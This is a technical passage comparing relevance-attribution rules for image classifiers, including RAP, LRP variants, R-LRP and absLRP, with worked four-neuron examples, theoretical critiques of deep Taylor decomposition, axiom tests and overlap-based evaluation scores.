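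The final version of the RAP paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, gives separate rules for the last layer, the hidden layers and the pixels.

At the last layer, RAP replaces the signed contributions to the logit with their absolute values and scales them to keep the total. With z_i for the contribution of neuron i to the logit being explained,

R_i = |z_i| · Σ_k z_k / Σ_k |z_k|

If the four-neuron example were the last layer, its contributions of 2, 1, −2 and 0 would sum to 1 and their absolute values to 5, so the relevances would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0. Bach and colleagues used this division to show that conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Nam and colleagues deliberately use it so that neuron 3 counts as much as neuron 1, but they apply it only once. After that, if the logit is positive, every relevance is positive, and its size represents the neuron's influence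 on the prediction.

In each hidden layer, RAP first divides the relevance of neuron j among its positive contributions, as the z+ rule does. It then hands out a further amount, ν_j, among the negative contributions:

ν_j = |z_j⁻| / (z_j⁺ + |z_j⁻|) · R_j

R̄_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ · R_j + z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻ · ν_j)

As before, z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions. Both fractions in the second line are positive, so an inhibiting neuron receives positive relevance whenever R_j is positive. The fraction in the first line is the negative side's share of all the absolute contributions. Nam and colleagues use absolute values because the signed total can be much smaller than either side, and dividing by it would then give a very large fraction. For example, contributions of 2, 1 and −2.99 have a signed total of 0.01. The negative side is 299 times as large as that total,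 but its share of the absolute total is about 0.5.

The layer below now holds too much relevance, since the positive contributions already received all of R_j and the ν_j came on top. RAP removes the surplus by subtracting the same amount from every active neuron in the layer:

Ψ = (1/Γ) · Σ_j ν_j

R_i = R̄_i − Ψ

Γ is the number of neurons in the layer with a nonzero activation, so Ψ changes abruptly when a neuron switches on or off. Inactive neurons keep a relevance of zero. This subtraction restores conservation and produces the first negative relevance.

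For the four-neuron example, now as part of a hidden layer and with a relevance of 1 to divide, the calculation runs like this:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share among positive contributions | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share among negative contributions | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Equal shift | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
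| Relevance | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 1 |

Negative contributions make up 2 of the 5 units of absolute contribution, so ν is 0.40, all of which goes to neuron 3. All four neurons are active, so each loses 0.10.

Real layers contain many upper neurons, and RAP adds up all their shares before it applies a single shift to the whole layer. In the example, U and V both contribute positively to the logit, so the last-layer rule leaves their relevances at 3 and 6. The hidden-layer rule then assigns 2.96 to A, 0.60 to B, 5.42 to C and 0.02 to D, which again sum to 9. A no longer vanishes and ranks second, behind C.

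RAP uses the z^B rule at the pixels, as many LRP composites do. It applies no further shift there, so the colours in the final map depend on the signs assigned in the hidden layers.

### Gaps in the published formulas

Several of the published equations are ambiguous, so two programmers could implement them differently. For example, the formula for the last layer has a single neuron i on the left but sums over all neurons on the right, so taken literally it would give every neuron the same relevance. It is clear from the surrounding text that each neuron should receive relevance according to its own contribution.

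The same formula enlarges each contribution to account for the bias, multiplying it by (S + b) / S, where S is the logit and b is the output neuron's bias. This approximately conserves relevance. In the version of the four-neuron example with a bias of 1, the contributions sum to 1 and the output is 2. The published factor is 1.5, which gives a total of 1.5, while the exact factor, S / (S − b), is 2 and gives the full output. The total falls short by b²/S, which is negligible when the bias is small compared with the logit. For the castle's logit of 11.03 and an assumed bias of 0.5, the error would be 0.02.

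In the hidden layers, the paper divides neurons into a positive and a negative group and defines the surplus as the relevance of the negative group. But neuron A above excites U and inhibits V, so it belongs to both groups. For the total to be correct, the surplus must mean the relevance that arrived through negative contributions, as in the formula for Ψ given here.

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, restate RAP with two differences from the original. First, their formula also scales down the positive side, by its own share of the absolute contributions. In the four-neuron example that share is 0.6, so the positive side would receive 0.6 and the negative side 0.4. Counted as positive amounts, these sum to 1, which would leave no surplus to subtract. Second,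 they describe the shift as applying to neurons with nonzero relevance, whereas Nam and colleagues apply it to neurons with nonzero activation. Neuron 4 is active but has received no relevance, so under this reading it would stay at zero and the other three would lose 0.13 each. This second difference matters little in a trained network, where weights are rarely exactly zero. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0, neuron 4 would end at about −0.10 under both readings.

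The code archive *wjNam/Relative_Attributing_Propagation* (2020), which accompanies the paper, is a better source for these details than the equations for anyone reimplementing RAP. Independent implementations can differ in more basic ways. PnPXAI's *RAP* documentation includes the code for a Python implementation that accepts a target class but always computes the map for the class the network predicts. If a user requests a "tiger cat" map of an image classified as "Bernese mountain dog", the program returns the map for the dog. It would therefore fail a test of whether maps change with the class, even if RAP itself would pass. It also starts the backward pass with 1 instead of the logit, so the relevance scores of two images do not reflect how high their logits were.

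### Low influence instead of evidence against

In the four-neuron example, RAP assigns different signs from every LRP rule in the previous section. Neuron 3 lowered the output by 2, but RAP gives it a relevance of 0.30, more than neuron 2, which raised the output by 1. Neuron 4 had no effect on the output and has the only negative score. Nam and colleagues state explicitly that the size of a contribution, not its direction, decides which neurons are important. Negative relevance therefore means low influence in RAP, whereas in LRP it means evidence against the class.

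Both methods normally use red for positive and blue for negative, so a reader can easily mistake one kind of map for the other. In Montavon's LRP map of the castle, a traffic sign was blue because it counted against "castle". If the sign lowered the logit substantially, RAP would tend to colour it red, along with the castle. Blue would mark regions such as an area of sky that activated some neurons but hardly affected the prediction. A user therefore cannot tell from a RAP map which parts of an image counted against the class, even though the map has many negative values.

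The zero point, where red changes to blue, also depends on how much inhibition the layer contains and how many of its neurons are active, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of influence. Neuron 4 is negative only because neuron 3 inhibits the output. If neuron 3 contributed nothing, there would be no surplus to shift the scores, and neuron 4 would score zero with the same activation and weight. In a large layer, an active neuron becomes negative when its share is smaller than the layer's average surplus.

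The ranking is less straightforward further down the network, where neurons can have negative relevance. RAP uses the same formula to divide that relevance among a neuron's inputs, so the inputs that influenced the neuron most receive the most negative shares. With a relevance of −1 instead of 1, the four-neuron example on its own would give −0.57, −0.23, −0.30 and 0.10. This makes some sense, because a neuron that mainly drives unimportant neurons is itself unimportant. But the bluest pixel in a map isn't necessarily the least influential. It may strongly drive low-ranked neurons, while a pixel with almost no effect on anything stays close to the layer's shift.

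When the logit is negative, the last-layer rule makes every relevance negative and reverses the ranking, so the most influential neuron gets the lowest relevance. This rarely matters for the predicted class, whose logit is the highest and usually positive, but it can matter for the map of an unlikely class. LRP-α1β0 has a similar weakness.

Nam and colleagues report that most of RAP's heatmaps for the ImageNet and Pascal VOC validation images clearly separated positive relevance on the object from negative relevance on the background, while the colours in other methods' heatmaps overlapped and looked purple. This separation is partly built into the method. The equal shift gives negative relevance, shown in blue, to every active neuron with a small share, and in a network trained to recognise objects, many of those neurons respond to the background. A clear separation is therefore weak evidence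 that RAP has correctly identified what the network used, and the case for RAP depends more on the paper's scores on object outlines and pixel removal.

Three of RAP's five original developers soon gave negative relevance yet another meaning. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, Nam, Choi and Lee (2020) define "hostile" factors, which interfere with finding the evidence for the target class. Positive scores mark relevance to the target class, and negative scores, shown in blue, mark relevance to competing classes. This is closer to the meaning of negative relevance in LRP. The change suggests that they wanted a map to show information about the class that a ranking by influence alone left out.

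### Fixed choices in place of parameters

RAP has no α, β or γ and uses one rule for all the hidden layers, so users don't have to assemble a composite and have fewer opportunities to adjust settings until a map looks right. Two people who run the same RAP program on the same network and image should get the same map, whereas LRP maps can differ because users can choose different rules and settings.

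The rule also avoids some known defects of LRP-αβ. In RAP, the relevance assigned to negative contributions shrinks with their size, whereas under LRP-α2β1 it does not. If neuron 3 contributed −0.01 instead of −2, its share before the shift would be 0.003. RAP also handles neurons without negative contributions, since ν is then zero and the positive contributions receive exactly the relevance available.

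The total magnitude of relevance also grows less from layer to layer under RAP. The absolute values of the four shares add up to 1.2, compared with 3 under LRP-α2β1 and 5 under LRP-0. An active neuron without a positive bias must have more positive than negative contribution, so ν is less than half of its relevance. The total magnitude can therefore at most double in a layer, and it comes close to doubling only if almost half of the contributions are negative.

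However, RAP still relies on choices, which it fixes in advance. The most consequential is the equal shift. Vukadin and colleagues call it "arbitrary" and say that RAP's developers do not justify it. This is slightly unfair, because Nam and colleagues do give a reason. Different feature maps, the grids of results from individual filters, are active in different places, and subtracting the same value everywhere is meant to preserve the important parts of each one. But other ways of removing the surplus remain possible. Dividing every share by 1.4, for example, would give 0.48, 0.24, 0.29 and 0. These shares sum to 1, apart from rounding, and keep the ranking. None of them is negative, so RAP's negative relevance comes from the choice to subtract rather than divide.

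Another fixed choice in RAP is to take absolute values only at the last layer. This removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class, which most LRP composites preserve at that layer by using LRP-0 or LRP-ε. In lower layers, the rule for negative contributions has a similar effect but weights them differently. In the four-neuron example, the last-layer rule assigns 0.4 to both neurons 1 and 3, whereas the hidden-layer rule assigns them 0.57 and 0.30. An inhibiting neuron therefore counts as much as an exciting one of the same strength in the last layer but less in all the others, and the paper does not justify this difference.

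At the last layer, RAP spreads the bias over the neurons by enlarging their contributions. In the hidden layers, the formulas leave the bias out, so a neuron's inputs receive all of its relevance even if a positive bias produced most of its activation. If a neuron is active only because of its bias and has no positive contributions, the relevance on its positive side can't be passed to any input, and conservation fails unless the software handles this case separately.

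### Two later methods with similar names

Two methods published since RAP also have "relative" in their names and are easy to confuse with it. Neither ranks neurons in RAP's sense.

Relative LRP, or R-LRP, is an attempt to get rid of small denominators. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds and found that LRP-0 gave large relevance to pixels that contributed little. They attribute this to divisions by totals close to zero. R-LRP leaves out the division by the total and divides by the number of inputs instead. For a fully connected layer,

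R_i = (1/M) · Σ_j z_ij · R_j

where M is the number of inputs to each neuron. In the four-neuron example, M is 4 and the shares are 0.5, 0.25, −0.5 and 0. Their signs have the same meaning as in LRP, and there are no parameters to tune.

The shares sum to 0.25 instead of 1. Nyiri and Gibaru describe this as conservation up to a multiplicative factor and consider it sufficient because only relative contributions matter for a map. But their formula does not apply the same factor to every neuron. Without the division, a neuron passes on its relevance multiplied by its own total, so strongly active neurons count for more. In the earlier example, U and V have relevances in the ratio 1 to 2 and activations of 3 and 6, so under R-LRP they pass on amounts in the ratio 1 to 4. The factor for the whole layer therefore depends on which neurons the image activates, and the relative contributions differ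 from those of LRP-0 even where no denominator is small.

Skip connections are an exception to the rule against small divisors. If R-LRP adds the relevance from the two branches of a ResNet block without rescaling, the difference in magnitude between them produces artefacts in the map. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each branch's relevance to restore its former total, which requires dividing by a sum that can be small.

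They tested R-LRP on digits by keeping only the most relevant pixels and turning the others black. With the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance, the network still classified more than 98% of the digits in each category correctly. This shows that R-LRP finds enough of the digit to identify it. It is weaker evidence that R-LRP is better than other rules, because all the LRP variants they compared quickly exceeded 95% accuracy when they selected pixels by signed relevance.

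Relative absolute magnitude LRP, or absLRP, is the method that Vukadin and colleagues proposed after criticising RAP. It keeps only positive contributions in the numerator, like the z+ rule, but divides by the absolute value of the whole total:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij⁺ / (|z_j| + ε) · R_j

Vukadin and colleagues motivate absLRP with a network of two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons whose activations are added to give the output. The first hidden neuron has weights of 2 and −1, and the second has weights of −5 and 6. Both have an activation of 1, so the output is 2. LRP-α1β0 divides the relevance equally between the inputs, because each hidden neuron passes half of the total to the one input it weights positively. Vukadin and colleagues argue that the second input deserves more, since it contributes 6 through its positive weight and the first input contributes only 2. Scaled to sum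 to 1, the inputs' relevances under absLRP are 0.25 and 0.75. If the second hidden neuron had weights of −17 and 18, the second input would receive nine times as much relevance as the first.

For the same network, RAP's hidden-layer rule gives the inputs relevances of 1.06 and 0.94, so it ranks the first slightly higher. This happens because RAP compares contributions within each hidden neuron and doesn't account for their larger scale in the second neuron. For a method that aims to rank by influence, this is a more serious problem than the arbitrariness of the shift. But absLRP also misrepresents the first input. It gives that input a quarter of the positive relevance, even though the input lowers the output (switching it off raises the output from 2 to 6).

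absLRP can still have the small denominators that R-LRP avoids, and it does not conserve relevance. For contributions of 2, 1 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1, the shares would be about 200, 100 and 0 if ε is tiny. absLRP gets negative values by starting with a relevance of 1 for the target class and −1/N for each other class, where N is the number of classes. Blue then marks pixels that support other classes more than the target.

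The table compares the hidden-layer rules on the four-neuron example with a relevance of 1.

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Sum | Meaning of negative relevance in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-α2β1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Evidence against the class |
| RAP | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 1 | Low influence |
| R-LRP | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | Evidence against the class |
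| absLRP | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Evidence for other classes |

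## What has been proved about the rules

Most of the rules in the last two sections conserve relevance but divide it very differently, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) looked for a stronger justification and tried to derive the division from calculus instead of choosing a formula that seemed reasonable.

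### A Taylor expansion for each neuron

Taylor's theorem approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and derivatives at that point. If the function is zero there, the first-order approximation consists entirely of terms that belong to individual inputs:

f(x) ≈ Σ_p ∂f/∂x_p · (x_p − x̃_p)

Here x̃ is the chosen point, called the root point, and the derivatives are taken at x̃. Each term is the relevance of one pixel. For a classifier of buildings, Montavon and colleagues imagine using the input photograph with the building blurred as the root point. Only the building's pixels differ between the two images, so only they receive relevance. For a deep network, however, the search for such an image can fail, and the nearest image with a score of zero may differ from the original by changes too small to see.

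Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the theorem to one neuron at a time. Take a neuron j whose relevance equals its activation, and move its inputs from their actual values a_i in some direction v_i until the neuron's total reaches zero. The ReLU stays on along the way, so the function is linear and the approximation is exact. Each input's share is its weight times the distance it moved, which works out as

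R_i←j = (w_ij v_i / Σ_i w_ij v_i) · R_j

The direction alone determines the shares. For the z+ rule, the inputs are activations of a previous ReLU layer, so they cannot be negative. The direction is found by reducing every activation that has a positive weight towards zero, all by the same percentage, and leaving the others unchanged. Then v_i is a_i for positive weights and zero otherwise, and the formula becomes the z+ rule. If the bias is zero or negative, the total reaches zero before any activation becomes negative.

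For pixels between l_i and h_i, the z^B rule comes from instead moving each pixel towards the bound that contributes least to the neuron's input. Then v_i is x_i − l_i for a positive weight and x_i − h_i for a negative one.

The table applies the formula to the four-neuron example, which has activations 2, 1, 1 and 1, weights 1, 1, −2 and 0, and an output of 1. The output is zero at all five root points.

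| Direction of movement | Root point | Shares | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations towards zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, −2, 0 | LRP-0 |
| Shortest path to a total of zero | 1.83, 0.83, 1.33, 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67, 0 | w² |
| Positive weights only, towards zero | 1.33, 0.67, 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 | z+ |
| Towards the worst value between −2 and 2 | 1.56, 0.67, 1.11, 1 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22, 0 | z^B |
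| Neuron 3 alone, upwards | 2, 1, 1.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | None |

Montavon and colleagues proved that the w², z+ and z^B rules conserve relevance and never produce negative relevance in a network with one hidden layer, no positive biases, and an output that sums the hidden activations. They then trained such a network, with 400 hidden neurons, to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The w² and z^B rules conserved relevance, as proved, while a single Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the output.

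Deeper networks need a further assumption, because the relevance of a hidden neuron is no longer equal to its activation. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues write it as R_j = a_j c_j and treat the factor c_j as a positive constant. Under the z+ rule,

c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ R_k / Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺

They argue that c_j is approximately constant because a_j affects it only indirectly, through sums over many neurons. With only a few neurons, however, c_j can be far from constant. If the four-neuron example is the top layer, c_j for neuron 1 is 1/3. Lowering that neuron's activation from 2 to 1.5 reduces c_j to 0.2, and lowering it to 1 turns the output off and reduces c_j to zero. The effect is smaller in a layer with thousands of inputs, but they give no bound on the error.

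### The root point decides the answer

The last row of the table shows the main problem with this derivation. Its root point is as legitimate as the others, yet it assigns all the relevance to neuron 3, the only one that lowered the output. One can obtain any shares for neurons 1, 2 and 3 that sum to 1 by moving each activation by its share divided by its weight.

None of the five points in the table has a negative value, so restricting the root point to possible activations does not rule out any of them. Choosing the nearest point would select the w² root point, which is 0.41 away from the actual activations, rather than the z+ root point, which is 0.75 away. The point that assigns everything to neuron 3 is 0.5 away. The z+ rule does not follow unless one also decides in advance to change only the inputs with positive weights.

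Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, extend this objection to whole networks. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region it is a linear function. Taylor's theorem gives an exact answer only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. They then distinguish two cases. If the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

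R_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i · (x_i − x̃_i)

which is gradient × input measured from x̃ instead of from zero. That is awkward for a method that was supposed to be more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, as they do for the z+ rule, their own derivatives enter the result. Nothing in the theory restricts those derivatives, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it can justify any explanation.

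They also checked where the root points fall in practice by computing them for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. A root point in the correct region must have the same gradient as the input. Every rule they tested failed this check for some root points, and for LRP-γ with γ = 1 only 38.7% passed. In 13.85% of cases, moving to the root point did not change the network's output, so the move could not explain the output. The network was tiny and untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about VGG-16, but a single counterexample shows that the rules do not guarantee valid root points. Larger networks have many more regions, which probably makes the problem worse.

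LRP's developers conceded part of this in their 2015 paper, which says that nobody can list every property of a meaningful map and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest. Sixt and Landgraf also quote a 2019 guide by Montavon and others, which advises users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". One can reasonably defend deep Taylor decomposition as a way of finding useful rules, which may work well even if the derivation is loose. On that defense, however, the derivation is not evidence that the maps are correct, and writers who call LRP trustworthy because of its theoretical foundation are claiming too much.

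At a single neuron, an input with a weight of zero gets a share of zero wherever the root point lies. Neuron 4 has a weight of zero, so no root point can reproduce the −0.10 that RAP assigns to it.

### LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The relationship between LRP-0 and gradient × input is on firmer ground. Ancona and colleagues proved it for ReLU networks without biases, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let g_j be the derivative of the logit with respect to the activation of neuron j, and suppose that every neuron in some layer has relevance a_j g_j. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the logit and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1. LRP-0 then gives neuron i in the layer below

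R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · a_j g_j

For an active ReLU neuron, a_j equals z_j, so the two cancel. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on, and its derivative is zero too. This leaves

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij g_j, summing over active neurons only

The sum is g_i by the chain rule, so R_i = a_i g_i. The same step works for every layer down to the pixels, where the relevance is x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i. The result still holds with max pooling if LRP uses the winner-takes-all rule, because the derivative also goes only to the largest activation.

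In the four-neuron example, both methods give 2, 1, −2 and 0. If the neuron fed a logit with a weight of 3, the logit would be 3, and both methods would give 6, 3, −6 and 0.

When a network has biases and z_j includes the bias, as in the definition of LRP-0 used here, a_j and z_j still cancel and the pixels still receive gradient × input. The bias receives b_j g_j, and only the sum over the pixels changes. Sarpong and Commey write that the equality fails when a network has biases, but this is true only if a program leaves the bias out of the denominator.

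The biases can receive a very large share of the relevance. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* reports an experiment with VGG-16 and 200 photographs in which the relevance of the pixels and biases summed to the logit to within about one part in a million. Under LRP-0, 92% of the logit went to the biases, compared with 16% under the z+ rule. An LRP-0 map can therefore satisfy conservation exactly even when the pixels account for less than a tenth of the score.

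The limit of LRP-γ is just as easy to prove. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by γ gives

R_i←j = a_i (w_ij/γ + w_ij⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ij/γ + w_ij⁺) · R_j

As γ grows, the terms with w_ij/γ vanish and the z+ rule remains, if the neuron has at least one positive contribution. In the example, neuron 3's share is −2 / (1 + 3γ), which is −0.06 for γ = 10 and −0.007 for γ = 100. At γ = 0.25, the setting in many composites, the share is still closer to the −2 of LRP-0 than to the zero of the z+ rule.

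### Choosing a rule means choosing a reference

Gibaru and Nyiri, who developed R-LRP, proposed a different foundation in November 2026. They treat relevance as a flow through the network's connections, from the logit down to the pixels and biases. At every hidden neuron, the amount flowing in must equal the amount flowing out. Very many flows satisfy this condition, so Gibaru and Nyiri add a reference, which is a set of numbers derived from the forward pass, one for each connection. The reference gives the proportions in which each neuron should divide its relevance.

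They compare the proportions in a flow with those in the reference by relative entropy. For positive proportions p_i and reference proportions q_i, it is

Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

and it is zero only if the two sets are identical. In the four-neuron example, the positive contributions are 2 and 1, so the reference proportions are 2/3 and 1/3. A flow that divided the relevance equally between neurons 1 and 2 would also conserve it, but its relative entropy would be 0.059. For references with negative numbers, Gibaru and Nyiri compare the magnitudes and separately require the signs to match.

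Their theorem states that exactly one conserving flow has a relative entropy of zero to a given reference, as long as no neuron's reference numbers sum to zero. Three familiar rules then differ only in the reference:

| Rule | Reference |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | All contributions, with their signs |
| z+ | Positive contributions only |
| LRP-αβ | Positive and negative contributions, each scaled to sum to 1 and then weighted by α and −β |

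The theorem covers networks with skip connections and puts the three rules in one framework. It is a weaker justification for any of them than it may sound. The minimum is always zero, so conservation and the reference never conflict. The theorem amounts to the statement that a rule which divides relevance in certain proportions is the only one that does so. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that it does not identify a correct reference or guarantee that a map is faithful to the network. The reference has the same role as the root point in deep Taylor decomposition.

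The framework leads to a fix for LRP-αβ. The rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has both positive and negative contributions, a condition that Gibaru and Nyiri say the literature leaves unstated. In one of their examples, a neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 has a relevance of 12. LRP-α2β1 passes on 24, so the relevance of the inputs sums to 18, although the output is 6. They fix this by using the z+ rule at such neurons. Here it passes on 6, 3 and 3, which sum to the neuron's relevance of 12, and the total over the inputs returns to 6.

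The opposite case can occur at the output, where a logit may have only negative contributions. If they sum to −4, LRP-α2β1 multiplies the relevance of −4 by −1 and assigns a total of +4 to the neurons that lowered the score. The repair for this case divides the −4 among these neurons in proportion to their contributions.

### Testing the rules against axioms

Another approach is to state in advance what any attribution should satisfy and check each rule against it. Three requirements, usually called axioms, are common:

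- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output, or to its difference from a baseline.
- Zero for an input without effect: an input that the function does not depend on receives nothing.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions.

Sarpong and Commey note that completeness follows from conservation. LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z+ rule therefore satisfy completeness if one counts the biases. LRP-ε does not, because it absorbs relevance, and LRP-αβ does so only with the repair.

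A small network separates the rules on the other two axioms. Suppose that two inputs can be zero or positive, and that the network computes

U = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), V = ReLU(x₁), S = U − V

The output S always equals x₂, so x₁ has no effect. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, U is 4, V is 3 and S is 1. With zero as the lowest pixel value for RAP's z^B rule, using each rule in both layers gives the following relevance.

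| Method | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-α2β1, repaired | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| z+ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| RAP | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Only LRP-0 gives x₁ a relevance of zero. The z+ rule ignores V, which cancels the effect of x₁ on U, so it gives x₁ three quarters of the relevance even though x₁ has no effect on the output. RAP counts the cancelling path as further influence and gives x₁ even more.

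The simpler network S = ReLU(x₂) computes the same function. All five methods assign 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ in this network, so four of them give different answers for the two networks. LRP-0 gives the same answer for both because derivatives depend only on the function. Sarpong and Commey say without proof that LRP's standard rules are implementation invariant for certain architectures, but most of those rules fail in this example, which is an ordinary ReLU network.

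Multiplying a hidden ReLU neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output. LRP-0, LRP-γ, LRP-αβ and the z+ rule still give the same map, since they use only the proportions among a neuron's inputs, but the map from LRP-ε with a fixed ε changes. In the four-neuron example with ε = 0.25, this rescaling would raise the share of relevance the neuron passes on from 80% to 98%.

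Implementation invariance is desirable if the map should describe the function, since networks that compute the same function should then have the same map. But a map meant to describe how a particular network arrives at its output can reasonably differ between a network that computes x₁ twice and cancels it and one that never uses x₁. RAP is meant to measure influence inside the network, so the second view suits it better.

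Even on that view, RAP can assign nonzero relevance to inputs that have no influence. Its paper shows conservation, apart from the exceptions for biases described in the previous section, but not the other two properties. RAP does not shift the relevance of pixels directly. However, a pixel connected only to neuron 4 would receive that neuron's −0.10 despite having no effect on the output, so zero in a RAP map does not mean "no effect".

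The shift also makes RAP sensitive to neurons that don't affect the output. Adding a fifth active neuron with an outgoing weight of zero would leave the output the same, but RAP would spread the surplus of 0.40 over five neurons instead of four. The relevance of neuron 1 would rise from 0.57 to 0.59 and that of neuron 4 from −0.10 to −0.08. The LRP rules that divide relevance in proportion to contributions would give the original four neurons the same relevance as before.

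LRP-0 does best on these tests, although its maps are noisy and it assigns most of VGG-16's logit to the biases. LRP-0 fails a fourth requirement, that if two inputs differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive some attribution. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) lists this requirement as "sensitivity". The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section is a counterexample. Its hidden neuron is off at x = 2, so none of the LRP rules can pass any relevance through it to x.

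More axioms would not necessarily produce a useful map. Montavon and colleagues give two maps that conserve a positive score and contain no negative relevance. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, and the other assigns everything to the first pixel. Further axioms can exclude these maps, but they cannot establish which question a user wants to answer. In the four-neuron example, LRP-0 gives 2 for neuron 1, which is how far the total before the ReLU would fall without it. The z+ rule gives two thirds, which is the share of the evidence in favour that came from neuron 1. Both rules conserve relevance but answer different questions, so proving conservation does not help a user choose between them.

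## Tests against object outlines and known answers

Researchers cannot choose a rule by proof alone, so they also compare relevance maps with a reference. For a photograph, the reference is usually a bounding box (the smallest rectangle around the labelled object) or a mask (the object's exact pixels). For an artificial scene, it can be the part of the picture a network needs to answer correctly. A map scores well if most of its relevance falls inside the reference.

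### Measures of overlap

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 25 of them on the object, and a map has 6 units of positive relevance on the object and 4 on the background. The outside-inside ratio divides the average relevance per pixel outside the object by the average inside:

(4 / 75) / (6 / 25) = 0.22

Lower values are better, and a map with the same relevance everywhere scores 1. The inside-total ratio is the object's share of all positive relevance, which is 0.6 in this example. Higher values are better, and a uniform map scores 0.25 because the object fills a quarter of the image.

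To compute intersection over union (IoU), one marks the pixels above a chosen threshold, then divides the number of pixels in both the marked area and the object by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a 100-pixel image contains a 25-pixel object. If 30 pixels are marked and 20 of them lie on the object, the IoU is 20 / 35 = 0.57. Mean intersection over union (mIOU) averages this fraction over the test images, and some papers also average in the score for the background. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels marked correctly, here 85%. It is less demanding, since a map with no marked pixels would still reach 75%.

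### RAP's scores

Nam and colleagues tested RAP with bounding boxes from ImageNet and with masks for 4,276 ImageNet images and 1,449 images from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs that often show several objects. The table gives the outside-inside ratio for positive relevance only (lower is better) and the mIOU in per cent (higher is better). The methods compared with RAP include Guided Backprop, which passes derivatives backward but drops negative values at every ReLU, and pattern attribution, which first learns from data which part of each neuron's input carries a signal.

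| Method | Outside-inside, VGG-16 | Outside-inside, ResNet-50 | mIOU, ImageNet | mIOU, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.341 | 0.166 | 62.23 | 55.60 |
| Pattern attribution | 0.415 | – | 58.05 | – |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.474 | 0.429 | 55.78 | 49.82 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 0.524 | 0.299 | 50.86 | 46.85 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.427 | 0.296 | 49.87 | 43.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.691 | 0.689 | 44.01 | 31.69 |

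RAP scores best in every column, and it leads LRP-α1β0 by about six percentage points of mIOU on both sets of masks.

The paper also reports a version of the outside-inside ratio that includes negative relevance. With P for the average positive relevance per pixel and N for the average size of the negative relevance,

μ = (P_out + N_in) / (P_in + N_out)

Under this formula, RAP scores 0.252 on VGG-16 and LRP-α2β1 scores 0.616. But the formula counts negative relevance on the object as an error, which makes sense only if negative relevance means low influence, as it does in RAP. If a dog's floppy ears lower the logit for "German shepherd", a correct LRP map has negative relevance on the ears, which worsens its score. A method whose positive and negative relevance both concentrate on the object in the same way scores exactly 1, the same as a uniform map. Guided Backprop, for example, goes from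 0.427 with positive relevance alone to 1.069 with both signs.

The ratio for positive relevance is a fairer comparison, though the equal shift probably improves RAP's ratio. If the relevance in the 100-pixel example is uniform within each region, subtracting 0.03 from every pixel and dropping negative values would halve the ratio to 0.11 without changing the order of the pixels. RAP subtracts in the hidden layers, so the effect on real maps is harder to calculate.

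The mIOU scores depend on the threshold. Nam and colleagues used the mean relevance for maps with only positive values and zero for maps with both signs. They needed different thresholds because a threshold of zero would mark almost the whole image in an LRP-α1β0 map. Zero suits RAP better than LRP-α2β1, because RAP's shift is designed to separate influential from uninfluential neurons at zero, while positive and negative points alternate across the object in LRP-α2β1 maps. Nam and colleagues report that the results were stable for other thresholds, including the median and various percentiles. RAP's mIOU lead over LRP-α1β0 is therefore the most convincing of these results.

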